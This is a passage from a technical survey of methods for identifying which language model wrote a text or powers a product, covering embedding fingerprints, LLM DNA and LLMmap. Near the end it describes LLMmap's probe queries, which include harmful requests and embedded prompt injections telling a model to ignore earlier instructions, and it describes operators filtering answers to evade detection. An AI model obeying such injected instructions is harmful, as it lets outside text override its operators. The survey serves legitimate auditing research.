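Modarres and colleagues divided the features into four groups and tested each group on their eight candidate models. The behavioural features are 25 counts and ratios describing length, layout, punctuation and repetition. The stylometric features cover vocabulary, function words and sequences of parts of speech. The lexical features count words, word pairs and short runs of characters. The last group is an embedding of the whole response, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small without fine-tuning. A logistic regression, again a linear classifier with a softmax, then chose among the eight models.

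The researchers measured accuracy on successively cleaner versions of the responses. They first cut 15 words from each end of any response over 50 words, to remove stock openings and closings. They then removed formatting, and finally punctuation, symbols and capitalization. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the full responses and also applied all the cleaning steps to the paraphrases.

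| Accuracy (%) | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Embedding | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Ends cropped | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Punctuation and capitals also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
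| Paraphrased, then fully cleaned | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

With all four feature groups, accuracy fell from 81.41% on the original text to 55.87% after both paraphrasing and cleaning. Guessing would give 12.5%. Lexical features were the strongest single group throughout, and on the original text, adding the other three groups raised accuracy by only about one point.

Paraphrasing alone hardly affected the behavioural features, because GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the length and the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists. Cleaning the paraphrases then lowered the combined features' score by another 16 points. This suggests that some of the evidence that survives paraphrasing is layout, although the cleaning also removed the opening and closing words.

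Accuracy also rises with the amount of text. For responses of at least 400 words, again paraphrased and cleaned, accuracy was about 50% on the full response, about 27% on 50 words from the end, and about 22% on 50 words from the beginning or middle. Closing passages may contain more of a model's habits, such as summarizing or offering further help, and these habits seem to partly survive rewriting.

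These accuracies are well below the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues' detector scored on paraphrased text. Modarres and colleagues had more candidates, far less training data and some prompts that allow little variation in the response. The lack of fine-tuning probably explains much of the gap, because word counts gave similar accuracies in the two studies, 80.1% with eight candidates and 85.5% with five. The simple final classifier matters less, since replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the combined accuracy only to 82.0%.

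### Do embeddings capture only meaning?

The results above show that a detector based on embeddings identifies a model by something other than what it writes about, even though developers of text-embedding models usually want texts with the same meaning to have similar vectors, whatever their style.

Removing formatting from the cropped responses lowers the accuracy of the embedding features from 60.8% to 56.2%, although the remaining words stay in place. Removing punctuation and capitals lowers it to 50.9%. At both steps, accuracy falls slightly more for the embeddings than for the word and character counts. Modarres and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses in Persian and Chinese, and removing formatting lowered the embeddings' accuracy by about four points in each language. They call the embedding features "semantic" but accept that the vectors also contain lexical and stylistic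 information.

The last cleaning step is weaker evidence because embedding models rarely process long texts without punctuation and may also represent their meaning less well. Removing headings and bold markers changes the text less, so the loss at that step is harder to explain by a poorer representation of meaning.

Other work supports the view that embeddings reflect both style and content. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that variation in style, as well as in topic, affects how widely the embeddings of a set of texts spread out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes semantic similarity models as encoding style and content in the same representation, and uses extra training to make an embedding model retain more factual content. This mixture helps identification because style is part of the evidence. It also means that an operator who asks a model for plain text will change the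 embeddings of its answers even if their content stays the same.

### Other prompts and other languages

A cue is more useful if it works on prompts and languages that the detector has not seen. When Modarres and colleagues held out one of their four prompt sets at a time, accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on the two sets that came from the same collection, and 68.6% and 67.9% on the other two. On average, holding out a set lowered accuracy by about six points compared with training on all four, a much smaller drop than cleaning or paraphrasing the text caused.

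The average for constrained tasks, such as combining given sources, is low, but results differ widely between models. On the held-out set, the classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers that combined given sources, but only 15% of GPT-4.1's. Part of this difference could arise because the classifier chooses Claude too often when it is unsure. The figures can't rule this out, because they don't count other models' texts that it wrongly assigned to Claude.

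Identifying the model is much harder when the language changes. When Modarres and colleagues trained and tested within one language, accuracy was 81.4% in English, 83.6% in Chinese and 86.4% in Persian. When they trained in one of these languages and tested in another, accuracy averaged 33.4%, with a low of 19.7% (Persian to English) and a high of 39.0% (English to Chinese). They left out the lexical features, which depend on a language's words and script. Embeddings alone averaged 30.6%, and the behavioural features did almost as well at 29.7%, since bullet points and headings look much the same in every language. Subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt raised accuracy with embeddings to 53.0%, but an auditor would need all eight answers.

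This is consistent with the 91.8% accuracy on responses translated into Chinese, because that detector was also trained on Chinese translations. Models have recognisable habits in each language, but a detector trained in one language can recognise only some of a model's habits in another.

Detectors work better across languages when they are trained on several. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on news articles in 18 languages, written by humans and by seven models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The best detectors reached an average F1 of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. When trained on only one, the best average across all 18 was 0.43 with English, 0.56 with Spanish and 0.68 with Russian. Training on a mixture of these three, with no more texts in total, raised it to 0.72.

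La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian works better because its many word endings help a detector learn deeper linguistic patterns. Eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, which must also help, but Russian was the best single training language for Greek, Arabic, Chinese and Hungarian too. An auditor who can collect texts in only a few languages should therefore not assume English is the best one to start with.

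*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer texts, using 928 generated books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. A fine-tuned multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.98 on Spanish books after training only on Italian ones. The same detector scored 0.68 on Italian books in unfamiliar genres, so a change of genre can lower the score more than a change to a closely related language. Chinese was the hardest language to transfer to, with an average F1 of 0.58 even with the larger training sets.

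Methods that count n-grams scored close to zero in most cross-language tests, apparently worse than guessing among five models. Scores could fall below chance because the detectors could decline to name a model when their confidence was low, and Greco and colleagues counted each refusal on a known model as a miss. More training data did not always help. The encoder trained on Chinese averaged 0.82 on the other languages with one to five training books per model but 0.63 with 10 to 30, perhaps because it learned more features specific to Chinese from the larger set.

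### Where the regularities come from

Training data are one source of the features that identify a model. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a neural classifier on text from six public base models of about the same size. It identified the right model 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Some of the strongest word-level cues looked like traces of how developers had prepared the data. One such cue for Sarashina2, a Japanese model, was "XXXX", which often stands in for masked phone numbers and email addresses.

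Mansour and Heckel tested the link to training data more directly. They trained a classifier on original pages from three web collections to identify which collection a page came from, then gave it text generated by three base models, each pretrained on one of the collections. It matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right collection, almost the same as its 89.76% accuracy on real pages. Since the classifier had not been trained on text from these models, it must have detected traces of the collections. One such trace is the blank lines between sentences that the text-extraction software often added to pages in DCLM-Baseline, one of the three collections.

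They also tested two models trained on mixtures of sources. A classifier assigned each generated text to a source, and each source's share of the texts roughly matched its share of the training data. When a model had not been trained on research papers or Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the classifier assigned almost none of its texts to either. Later training also leaves traces, and a model fine-tuned on another model's answers can take on some of that model's habits.

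Models trained on the same data can also produce distinguishable text. Suzuki and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens and changed one detail at a time. For each comparison, they generated up to a million texts from each of three models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each text, a task where random guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Word counts (%) | Neural classifier (%) |
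| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of weights (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4 | 49.4 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Random seed | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Initial weights only | 38.0 | 39.9 |

The random seed determines both a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Changing the order alone affected word frequencies about as much as changing both. The word-count classifier still scored 38.0% when only the initial weights differed, so Suzuki and colleagues go too far in inferring that these weights don't affect word frequency. Data order has a similar effect in fine-tuning, where three copies of one pretrained model that saw the same data in different orders could be told apart 40.3% of the time.

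These effects are real but small. Even with a million training texts per model, the classifier got the seed wrong more than half the time. Its accuracy also fell as the models trained on more tokens, up to a trillion, both for models that differed only in their initial weights and for those that differed only in data order. Developers now train on many trillions of tokens, so the seed probably contributes little to the differences between commercial models, which also differ in data, size and tuning.

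*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that a model keeps a fingerprint of its random seed throughout training, and that the fingerprints of different seeds don't converge even when the models train on the same data in the same order. But its method uses the model's hidden states or its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. These could retain a trace of the seed that is too faint to find in the text.

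## Averaged response embeddings

A trained detector needs labelled texts from every candidate model and must be retrained whenever a candidate is added. An auditor can avoid retraining by averaging the embeddings of each model's responses and using the average as that model's fingerprint. Adding a model then requires only a set of its responses, and the existing fingerprints stay the same.

### Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting

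Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting (SEF) is a simple version of this idea that Shao and colleagues designed as a baseline for LeaFBench. To elicit different behaviors from a model, they took prompts from four public datasets. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. ETHICS contains moral problems, PubMedQA covers biomedical research, and HumanEval consists of tasks that require writing a short program from a description.

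The auditor sends the same N prompts to the source and the suspect, and an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, converts every response into a vector. If e_i is the embedding of model M's response to prompt i, the fingerprint of M is the mean:

F_M = (1/N) × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N)

The score for a pair of models is the cosine similarity of their fingerprints:

s = (F_source · F_suspect) / (‖F_source‖ × ‖F_suspect‖)

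This is the earlier cosine calculation, where the dot means the sum of products and the double bars mean the length of a vector. If s is above a threshold τ, the auditor concludes that the suspect derives from the source. To choose from a list of candidates, the auditor can compute s for each one and pick the one with the highest value.

SEF requires no training, but to choose τ, the auditor needs some pairs of models whose relationship is known. It is also not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.581 on LeaFBench. Some of its weaknesses result from averaging.

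### Noise and bias in the mean

A model that samples its words at random gives a different response each time, so its fingerprint contains noise. Let γ be the average squared distance between the embedding of one response and the mean that the model would approach if it answered the same prompt endlessly. If the auditor sends m prompts r times each and the responses are independent, the noise in the fingerprint has an expected squared size of

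γ / (m × r)

This happens because the errors of independent responses point in different directions and partly cancel. The squared length of their sum grows in proportion to the number of responses, mr, but averaging divides it by (mr)², so the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(mr). Suppose a response is typically 0.6 from its mean, so γ is 0.36. The typical error of the fingerprint is then 0.06 with 100 responses and 0.006 with 10,000.

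The choice of prompts biases the fingerprint, and collecting more responses does not remove this bias. With more responses, the fingerprint approaches the model's average behaviour on the prompts in the set, which may differ from its average behaviour on other prompts. For example, two models may write code in the same style but give moral advice in different styles. If 90% of the prompts ask for code and the rest ask moral questions, the distance between the two fingerprints is only a tenth of the distance between the models' average responses to the moral questions. Asking every prompt a thousand times, or adding prompts in the same proportions, makes the estimate of this distance more precise but does not increase the distance.

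An experiment by Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on questions and answers from Yahoo, including some material about politics and government for half of the copies. They then gave each copy a position based on its responses, using a method related to averaging. Five questions about politics separated the two halves clearly, while five questions on topics absent from all the training data separated them much less well. Questions on absent topics also did worse than political ones at every other number of questions tested.

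### When shared content dominates

Since every model answers the same prompts, all the fingerprints describe text about the same subjects. Cosine similarity then mostly measures what the models have in common. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, where the first reflects the subject and the second reflects the style. Two candidate models have the fingerprints A = (10, 1) and B = (10, −1), and the suspect is S = (10, 0.8). In style, S is close to A and far from B, but the cosines are almost equal:

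cosine(S, A) = (100 + 0.8) / (10.03 × 10.05) ≈ 0.9998

cosine(S, B) = (100 − 0.8) / (10.03 × 10.05) ≈ 0.984

A has the higher score, so an auditor who only has to choose between A and B would still be right. A threshold would be harder to use, because even the wrong candidate scores 0.984 and a slight change in the prompts could move all the scores by more than the gap between A's and B's.

Subtracting the common centre of A and B, (10, 0), removes the shared content. This leaves (0, 1) for A, (0, −1) for B and (0, 0.8) for S, so S now has a cosine similarity of 1 with A and −1 with B.

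Centring makes the right answer obvious, but a wrong answer can score just as high. Suppose an unrelated model has the fingerprint U = (10, 0.1). Centring changes it to (0, 0.1), which points in the same direction as A, so it also scores 1.

| | S with A | S with B | U with A | U with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.9998 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Cosine after centring | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
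| Straight-line distance | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The distances in the last row show that S is very close to A, while U is about halfway between the candidates. Centring moves every fingerprint by the same amount, so it does not affect these distances. An auditor who uses centred cosines therefore also needs to check how far the suspect is from its best match.

The centre also depends on which models are on the list. If a third candidate, C = (10, 3), joins A and B, the centre moves to (10, 1). A then becomes (0, 0), which has no direction, and S becomes (0, −0.2), which has a cosine of 1 with B, even though S is still only 0.2 from A. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so such complete reversals should be rare. But a score based on centred directions can still change when someone adds a model to the database.

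### Subtracting the average response to each prompt

Modarres and colleagues tested a finer form of centring, the prompt-neutralized embedding. They computed a separate centre for every prompt by averaging the embeddings of all the candidates' responses to it. If e_k is candidate k's embedding for some prompt and there are K candidates, the new vector is

e′_k = e_k − (1/K) × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_K)

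With eight candidates, this equals 7/8 of the difference between the embedding of one model's response and the average embedding of the other seven. It describes how a model's response differs from other models' responses to the same question.

Neutralizing the embeddings raised the accuracy of choosing among eight models from 66.04% to 83.75% on unedited text. This was slightly better than the 81.41% reached by combining all four kinds of features. On responses that had been both paraphrased and fully cleaned, accuracy rose from 41.90% to 59.39%.

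The improvement must come from using a different centre for each prompt. Modarres and colleagues classified single responses with a logistic regression. Subtracting one fixed vector from every embedding would not help this classifier, because its learned constants can already offset a fixed shift. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in subject matter, which otherwise act as noise when the classifier compares responses to different prompts.

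However, the auditor needs every candidate's response to the same prompt. A company checking a reseller with 200 prompts and eight candidates would have to collect 1,600 reference responses, which it could reuse until one of the models changes. If the prompt behind an anonymous text is unknown, nobody can compute the centre. Modarres and colleagues therefore treat the method as a way to study fingerprints, not as an ordinary detector.

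### What an average leaves out

Two models can behave differently and still have the same mean embedding. Suppose model X answers a prompt with a bulleted list half the time, embedded at (10, 1), and with continuous prose the other half, embedded at (10, −1). Model Y always mixes the two, embedded at (10, 0). Both models have a mean of (10, 0), so SEF gives them a perfect score however many responses the auditor collects, with or without centring.

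An auditor can detect the difference by comparing the whole sets of responses. One measure that does this is the energy distance. Its square is twice the average distance between a response from X and one from Y, minus the average distance between two independent responses from X, minus the same for Y. In the example, every response from X is 1 away from every response from Y. Two responses from X are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart the other half, so their average distance is 1, and two responses from Y are always 0 apart:

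squared energy distance = 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1

If X and Y gave the same responses equally often, the result would be 0. Helm and colleagues (2026) allow distances of this kind in place of distances between means. The auditor then needs more queries, because a single response to a prompt can't show how much the responses vary.

SEF also averages over prompts, which hides how a model's behaviour depends on the prompt. Suppose model X's style coordinate is 1 on coding questions and −1 on moral questions, and model Y's is the reverse. With equal numbers of each type of question, both coordinates average 0, even though they differ by 2 on every question. Keeping the prompts separate preserves this difference.

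### The data kernel perspective space

The data kernel perspective space is a map of models built by averaging each model's repeated responses to the same query while keeping different queries separate. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build it. The auditor sends m queries to each of n models, r times each, and embeds every response as a vector of p numbers. The auditor then averages the r vectors for each model and query. The m averages for model i form the rows of an m × p matrix, X_i.

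The distance between models i and k is

D_ik = (1/m) × ‖X_i − X_k‖_F

where the Frobenius norm, ‖ ‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The subtraction compares the models' responses to the first query with each other, then their responses to the second, and so on. In the example of coding and moral questions, it finds the difference that SEF misses.

The result is a table of distances between every pair of models. Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map, much as one could reconstruct the layout of a country from a table of distances between its cities. The classical version squares every distance and computes

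B = −½ × H D² H

where D² is the table of squared distances and multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column average zero. B then contains the dot products between the models' positions, measured from the centre of the map. The eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues give the directions in which the models differ the most. Keeping d of them, and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every model d coordinates.

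For A, B and S in the earlier example, the straight-line distances are 2 between A and B, 0.2 between A and S, and 1.8 between B and S. A one-dimensional map reproduces these distances, with A at 0.73, B at −1.27 and S at 0.53. The large shared coordinate, 10, disappears because the method uses only the differences between models. The mirror image, with A at −0.73, B at 1.27 and S at −0.53, fits the distances equally well, so the map has no fixed orientation. Adding a model can also change every model's coordinates. For enrolment, it is therefore safer to store the matrices X_i than the map positions.

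Helm and colleagues tried the method on 550 "models" that were all the same copy of Llama 2 7B Chat and differed only in one sentence placed before every query. For half of them, the sentence described the achievements of the statistician R. A. Fisher, and for the other half, his support for eugenics. The queries were 100 questions about Fisher, and the first coordinate of the map separated the two groups. A model's nearest neighbour on the map also gave an estimate of how often the model would say yes when asked whether Fisher was great, and these estimates improved with more models and queries.

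This result is useful for studying behaviour, but it is a reason for caution when identifying a model, because all 550 models had the same weights and one added sentence was enough to separate their embeddings. The queries were on the same subject as the sentence, which probably made its effect unusually large, but an operator's system prompt can be far longer than one sentence.

### What the theorems guarantee

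The auditor sees only a limited number of responses, so the map is an estimate. For a given set of queries and embedding model, the true map is the one the auditor would get from the exact mean of each model's responses to each query. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimate approaches the true map under certain conditions. The paper uses a version of multidimensional scaling that searches for the positions whose distances best match the table.

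With a fixed set of models and queries, the distances on the estimated map approach those on the true map as the number of repeated responses, r, grows. However, the proof shows this only for a suitable infinite sequence of values of r. The positions match only after rotating, reflecting and shifting the map.

If the number of queries also grows, Acharyya and colleagues must also assume that the true distance between every pair of models converges, and that the noise per response, γ, averaged over the queries and divided by r, goes to zero. If γ stays below a fixed cap, r can grow arbitrarily slowly relative to the number of queries. When the number of models grows too, they also assume that the models are drawn independently from a limited region of possible behaviours.

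Dividing by m in the formula for D causes a problem with the first assumption. If two models are typically a distance δ apart on each query, the Frobenius norm is about δ√m, and dividing it by m gives δ/√m, which shrinks to zero as the number of queries grows. Text embeddings have limited length, so the same happens to every pair, and in the limit all the models are at one point. Dividing by √m instead gives δ for any number of queries, and the same condition on the noise is then enough for the estimated distances to approach the true ones. A later paper by some of the same researchers makes this change, while *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) still divides by m. For a fixed set of queries, the choice affects only the scale of the map.

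Helm and colleagues extended the 2024 results to predictions made from the map, such as whether a model's training data included sensitive material. Under further technical assumptions, a classifier trained on the estimated positions does as well, in the limit, as one trained on the true positions. They note that this result doesn't establish how much information the true positions contain. If two models have the same mean response to every query, they share a position on the true map, so collecting more responses will not help distinguish them.

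These are all results about limits. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, give a bound for a finite number of responses, using the version of the map that divides by √m. After the best possible rotation, the difference between the estimated and true maps is, with high probability, at most

K × [C × n / √(m × r) + Γ / r] / √λ

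Here Γ is a cap on γ, and λ is the smallest of the d eigenvalues that the map uses, which measures how widely the models spread in the direction where they spread least. C depends on the distribution of the responses, and K depends on the number of dimensions and on how unequal the eigenvalues are. The bound assumes that the averaged embeddings rarely fall far from their mean and that the true map keeps the same number of dimensions as more models are added. It also assumes that the term in square brackets is less than half of λ, so that noise does not hide the models' spread in that direction.

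The error vanishes as the number of models grows only if λ grows too. Acharyya and colleagues show that λ grows when the models fall into a fixed number of groups, the models in each group have identical average responses, and each group keeps a steady share of the total. This might roughly describe a few base models with many light modifications, but it does not describe a market in which each new model behaves somewhat differently from all the others.

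Acharyya and colleagues tested the bound with two queries and up to several dozen "models" made from Gemma-2-2b-it, which had only four distinct average behaviours among them. For 20 models, the error was 0.0077 and the bound was 0.0184. They drew about 3,800 responses per model and query, or roughly 150,000 in total, with replacement from a stored pool of 5,623 per model and query. The theorem doesn't give the value of C, which they set to 0.0005 in their simulations. The bound therefore shows how the error should fall with more responses, but an auditor can't use it to calculate how many responses to collect.

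The term Γ/r does not shrink with more queries, because noise adds to the distance between two models' averages. With division by √m, the expected squared distance between two models is the true squared distance plus the sum of their γ values divided by r. If γ is 0.36 for both and r is 1, even two copies of the same model will be about 0.85 apart, whether the auditor uses ten queries or ten thousand.

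Despite this, Helm and colleagues used a single response per query in their 2024 experiments. That can work if all the models are about equally noisy, because the noise then adds the same amount to every squared distance and doesn't change their order. It works less well if the sampling settings differ, because a copy that runs at a high temperature will seem further from every model, including the original.

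### LLM DNA

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, describe a fingerprint that also keeps the prompts separate but does not need multidimensional scaling. They define the "DNA" of a language model as a short vector that preserves distances between models. If d(f, g) measures how much models f and g differ in their behaviour over all possible inputs, and τ_f and τ_g are their DNA vectors, there must be two positive constants, c₁ and a larger c₂, such that for every pair of models

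c₁ × d(f, g) ≤ ‖τ_f − τ_g‖ ≤ c₂ × d(f, g)

Mathematicians call such a mapping bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand inequality means a small change in behaviour changes the DNA only slightly, which Wu and colleagues call inheritance. The left-hand inequality means models with similar DNA behave similarly, which they call genetic determinism.

They prove that such vectors exist for any finite set of K models. The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result that a suitable random projection can reduce the dimension of any finite set of vectors while nearly preserving the distances between them. The required dimension grows with the logarithm of K, so squaring the number of models doubles it. Bringing c₁ and c₂ closer together, which preserves distances more faithfully, requires more dimensions.

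This result holds for any finite collection of vectors, so it is not specific to language models. The biological terms also suggest more than the proof establishes. If fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour a lot, its DNA must by definition change a lot too. Two models from different developers that behave alike must have similar DNA, although neither descends from the other.

The practical method works on a sample of prompts. Wu and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of six public datasets, including SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model answers each of the 600 prompts once, and an embedding model, by default Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each response into a vector. The method joins the 600 vectors end to end into one very long vector, E, and then multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers, R:

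τ = R × E

Each number in the DNA is a weighted sum of all the numbers in E, with random weights. The method uses the same R for every model.

LLM DNA joins the embeddings of a model's responses into one long row instead of averaging them. Before the projection, this row contains the same numbers as the perspective space's table with one response per query, and the distances between models are the same apart from a constant factor. The two methods differ in how they shorten the result. Multidimensional scaling keeps the directions in which the current models differ most, so the map depends on which models are included. A random projection does not depend on the other models, so a model's DNA stays the same when another model is added, but the projection does not concentrate on the directions that separate the models best. With a single response per prompt, both methods also retain the full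 sampling noise.

Wu and colleagues computed the DNA of 305 open models from 153 organisations and tested whether they could use it to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. They took 83 related pairs from relationships documented on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and drew 83 random pairs as the unrelated ones. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.979 with the default embedding model and 0.992 with BGE, a much smaller one. PhyloLM, an earlier method that compares the tokens models produce, had an AUC of 0.788. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related gave 0.606, so the result does not just reflect who released each model.

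These scores are very high, but each test set had only about 33 pairs, and two models picked at random are usually easy to tell apart. LLM DNA did less well when *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LeaFBench, again with a support vector machine. Its AUC was 0.806, much better than SEF's, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 29.2% of true pairs, almost the same as SEF's 28.2%. Many of LeaFBench's suspect models run with unusual system prompts, sampling settings or document retrieval, which may explain much of the drop. *SetPrint* belongs to a group of methods that embed how a model's responses change when the prompt changes.

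Wu and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's DNA. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten mathematics problems moved its DNA by 0.69, and training it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. It seems unlikely that ten examples changed the model's habits almost as much as 10,000 did. A tiny change in the weights can lead a model to start a response with a different word and then continue differently. With one response per prompt, these chance differences could account for much of the 0.69.

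They then used the distances between DNA vectors to draw a family tree of the models, with a method biologists use for species. The tree broadly follows the order in which the models appeared and places Llama 3 after Llama 2. On a separate two-dimensional plot, Vicuna 7B, whose developers say only that they fine-tuned it from Llama, sits among the base versions of Llama. A model's position suggests where to look for its origin but does not prove descent.

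To test how much the DNA depends on the prompts, Wu and colleagues computed it from two sets of 200 prompts, drawn from separate datasets, and compared the distances between models. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78, so one accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other. The broad arrangement of the models was similar, but the distance between a particular pair could change considerably. The DNA therefore depends partly on the prompts, although Wu and colleagues conclude that its structure does not.

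Prompts that were each a string of 100 random English words distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones about as well as real questions did, with an AUC of 0.987. The auditor must still give every model the same prompts in the same order, because each position in E corresponds to one prompt. Changing the prompts for a database of DNA vectors therefore requires querying every enrolled model again.

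## Choosing queries and combining several responses

LLM DNA uses 600 prompts from public datasets, without selecting them for how well they separate models. An auditor who picks prompts carefully needs far fewer; LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues, uses eight.

### What makes a good query

Pasquini and colleagues want a query to have two properties. Different models should answer it differently, which they call inter-model discrepancy. A single model should answer it in much the same way however its operator has configured it, which they call intra-model consistency. Both properties depend on the average distance, d, between two answers to the query:

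discrepancy = average of d(answer from model v, answer from model v′), over pairs of different models

variation = average of d(answer under configuration s, answer under configuration s′), over pairs of configurations of one model

A good query has high discrepancy and low variation. "What is 2 + 2?" has almost no variation, but it is useless because every model answers 4. A request for a poem has high discrepancy, but one model's poems also differ from each other, and a system prompt can change them completely.

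These formulas rate queries one at a time, whereas an auditor needs a set of queries that work well together. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026) treats the choice as a covering problem. For every pair of candidates, the set must contain at least one query that the two answer differently enough. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and one query separates A from B and C. A second query that does the same covers no new pair, however large the difference in answers. A query that separates B from C completes the set, even if it separates no other pair.

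With 42 candidates there are 861 pairs to cover. If some queries take more resources than others, finding the set that covers every pair with the fewest resources is the weighted set cover problem, and an exact solution is slow to compute when there are many queries to choose from. Thinking in terms of covering pairs also helps explain why Pasquini and colleagues found that queries weak on their own can improve a set considerably.

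### LLMmap's eight queries

Some of LLMmap's queries are about the model itself, such as the size of its training set or the cutoff date of its training data. The answers are often made up, but they tend to differ between model versions. Of the questions about identity, "Who created you?" worked best, because system prompts affect its answer less than the answer to "What's your name?".

Other queries rely on the model's safety training. Most models refuse when asked how to build a bomb, and each has its own stock wording for refusals. For example, Mixtral 8x7B tends to restate the harmful request, while GPT-4o doesn't. Operators rarely want to override refusals, so refusals change little with the system prompt. Contested questions, such as whether climate change is a pressing issue, have a similar advantage and get longer answers. Another query is a greeting in both French and Spanish, and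 models differ in which language they use to reply.

Three of the eight queries also contain a prompt injection, text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Adding one to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%. Adding one to harmful requests, which models refuse anyway, made little difference.

Pasquini and colleagues chose the eight queries from a pool of about 50, some written by them and some by ChatGPT from their examples. They used a greedy search. They first trained a classifier on the answers to each query alone and kept the query with the highest accuracy. They then tried adding each remaining query, kept the best addition, and repeated until they had eight. Choosing eight queries from 50 this way takes 372 rounds of training, whereas testing every possible set of eight would take about 537 million. A greedy search can miss the best set, and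 Pasquini and colleagues don't claim to have found it.

The researchers also ran the search on 30 everyday instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public dataset, and on 30 questions that GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. LLMmap's own queries gave the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-4o's. Everyday instructions still identified about 90% of models when the researchers used enough of them without any selection, so the benefit of specialised queries is mainly that fewer are needed.

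Specialised queries are also easier to block. In a simulation where the operator replaced every answer that named a model or its developer, or that contained a refusal, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Pasquini and colleagues then switched to queries from the other families and recovered most of the lost accuracy. An operator who doesn't know which queries to expect would have to alter the model's ordinary answers too, which would make the product worse.

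### How LLMmap combines the answers

For each query, an embedding model turns the query and the answer into vectors of 1,024 numbers each. LLMmap joins the two end to end, and a learned layer compresses the resulting 2,048 numbers to 384. Including the query helps the classifier handle queries that the auditor has reworded.

The eight compressed vectors then enter a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models are built on. In each of its three layers, every vector takes in information from the others, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. An extra vector, which always starts with the same learned values, collects the information useful for identification. Transformers normally also receive each item's position, but LLMmap leaves this out, so the order of the queries doesn't matter.

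A final layer and a softmax turn the extra vector into probabilities for the 42 candidates, as in the detectors described earlier. Training adjusts about eight million weights and leaves the embedding model alone. (Another version of LLMmap has no final layer and uses the extra vector itself as a fingerprint.)

Plain averaging gives every answer the same weight. The transformer can learn that a refusal is stronger evidence for some models than for others, or that two answers are more informative together than separately, but it needs labelled examples from every candidate under many configurations.

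To create these examples, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with different temperatures, penalties on repeated words and system prompts. About a fifth of the applications also used document retrieval or instructions to reason step by step. For training, each model answered the queries under 75 configurations. The test configurations shared no system prompts, templates or sampling settings with the training ones, except a temperature of zero.

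LLMmap identified the right version about 90% of the time with three queries and 95.3% of the time with all eight, by which point accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy was at least 90% on 41 of the 42 versions. The exception was Llama 3 70B Instruct, at about 85%, which LLMmap often confused with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

The test system prompts came from the same collection of 60 as the training ones, so the two sets were probably similar in length and style.

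### Why several weak answers make a strong one

Pooling helps even if each answer is weak evidence. Suppose a detector has to choose between two models and is right 70% of the time on a single response. The auditor collects 11 responses and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least six of the 11 decisions are right is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k)

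where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k decisions are right. The total is 0.92. With three responses it is 0.78, and with five it is 0.84.

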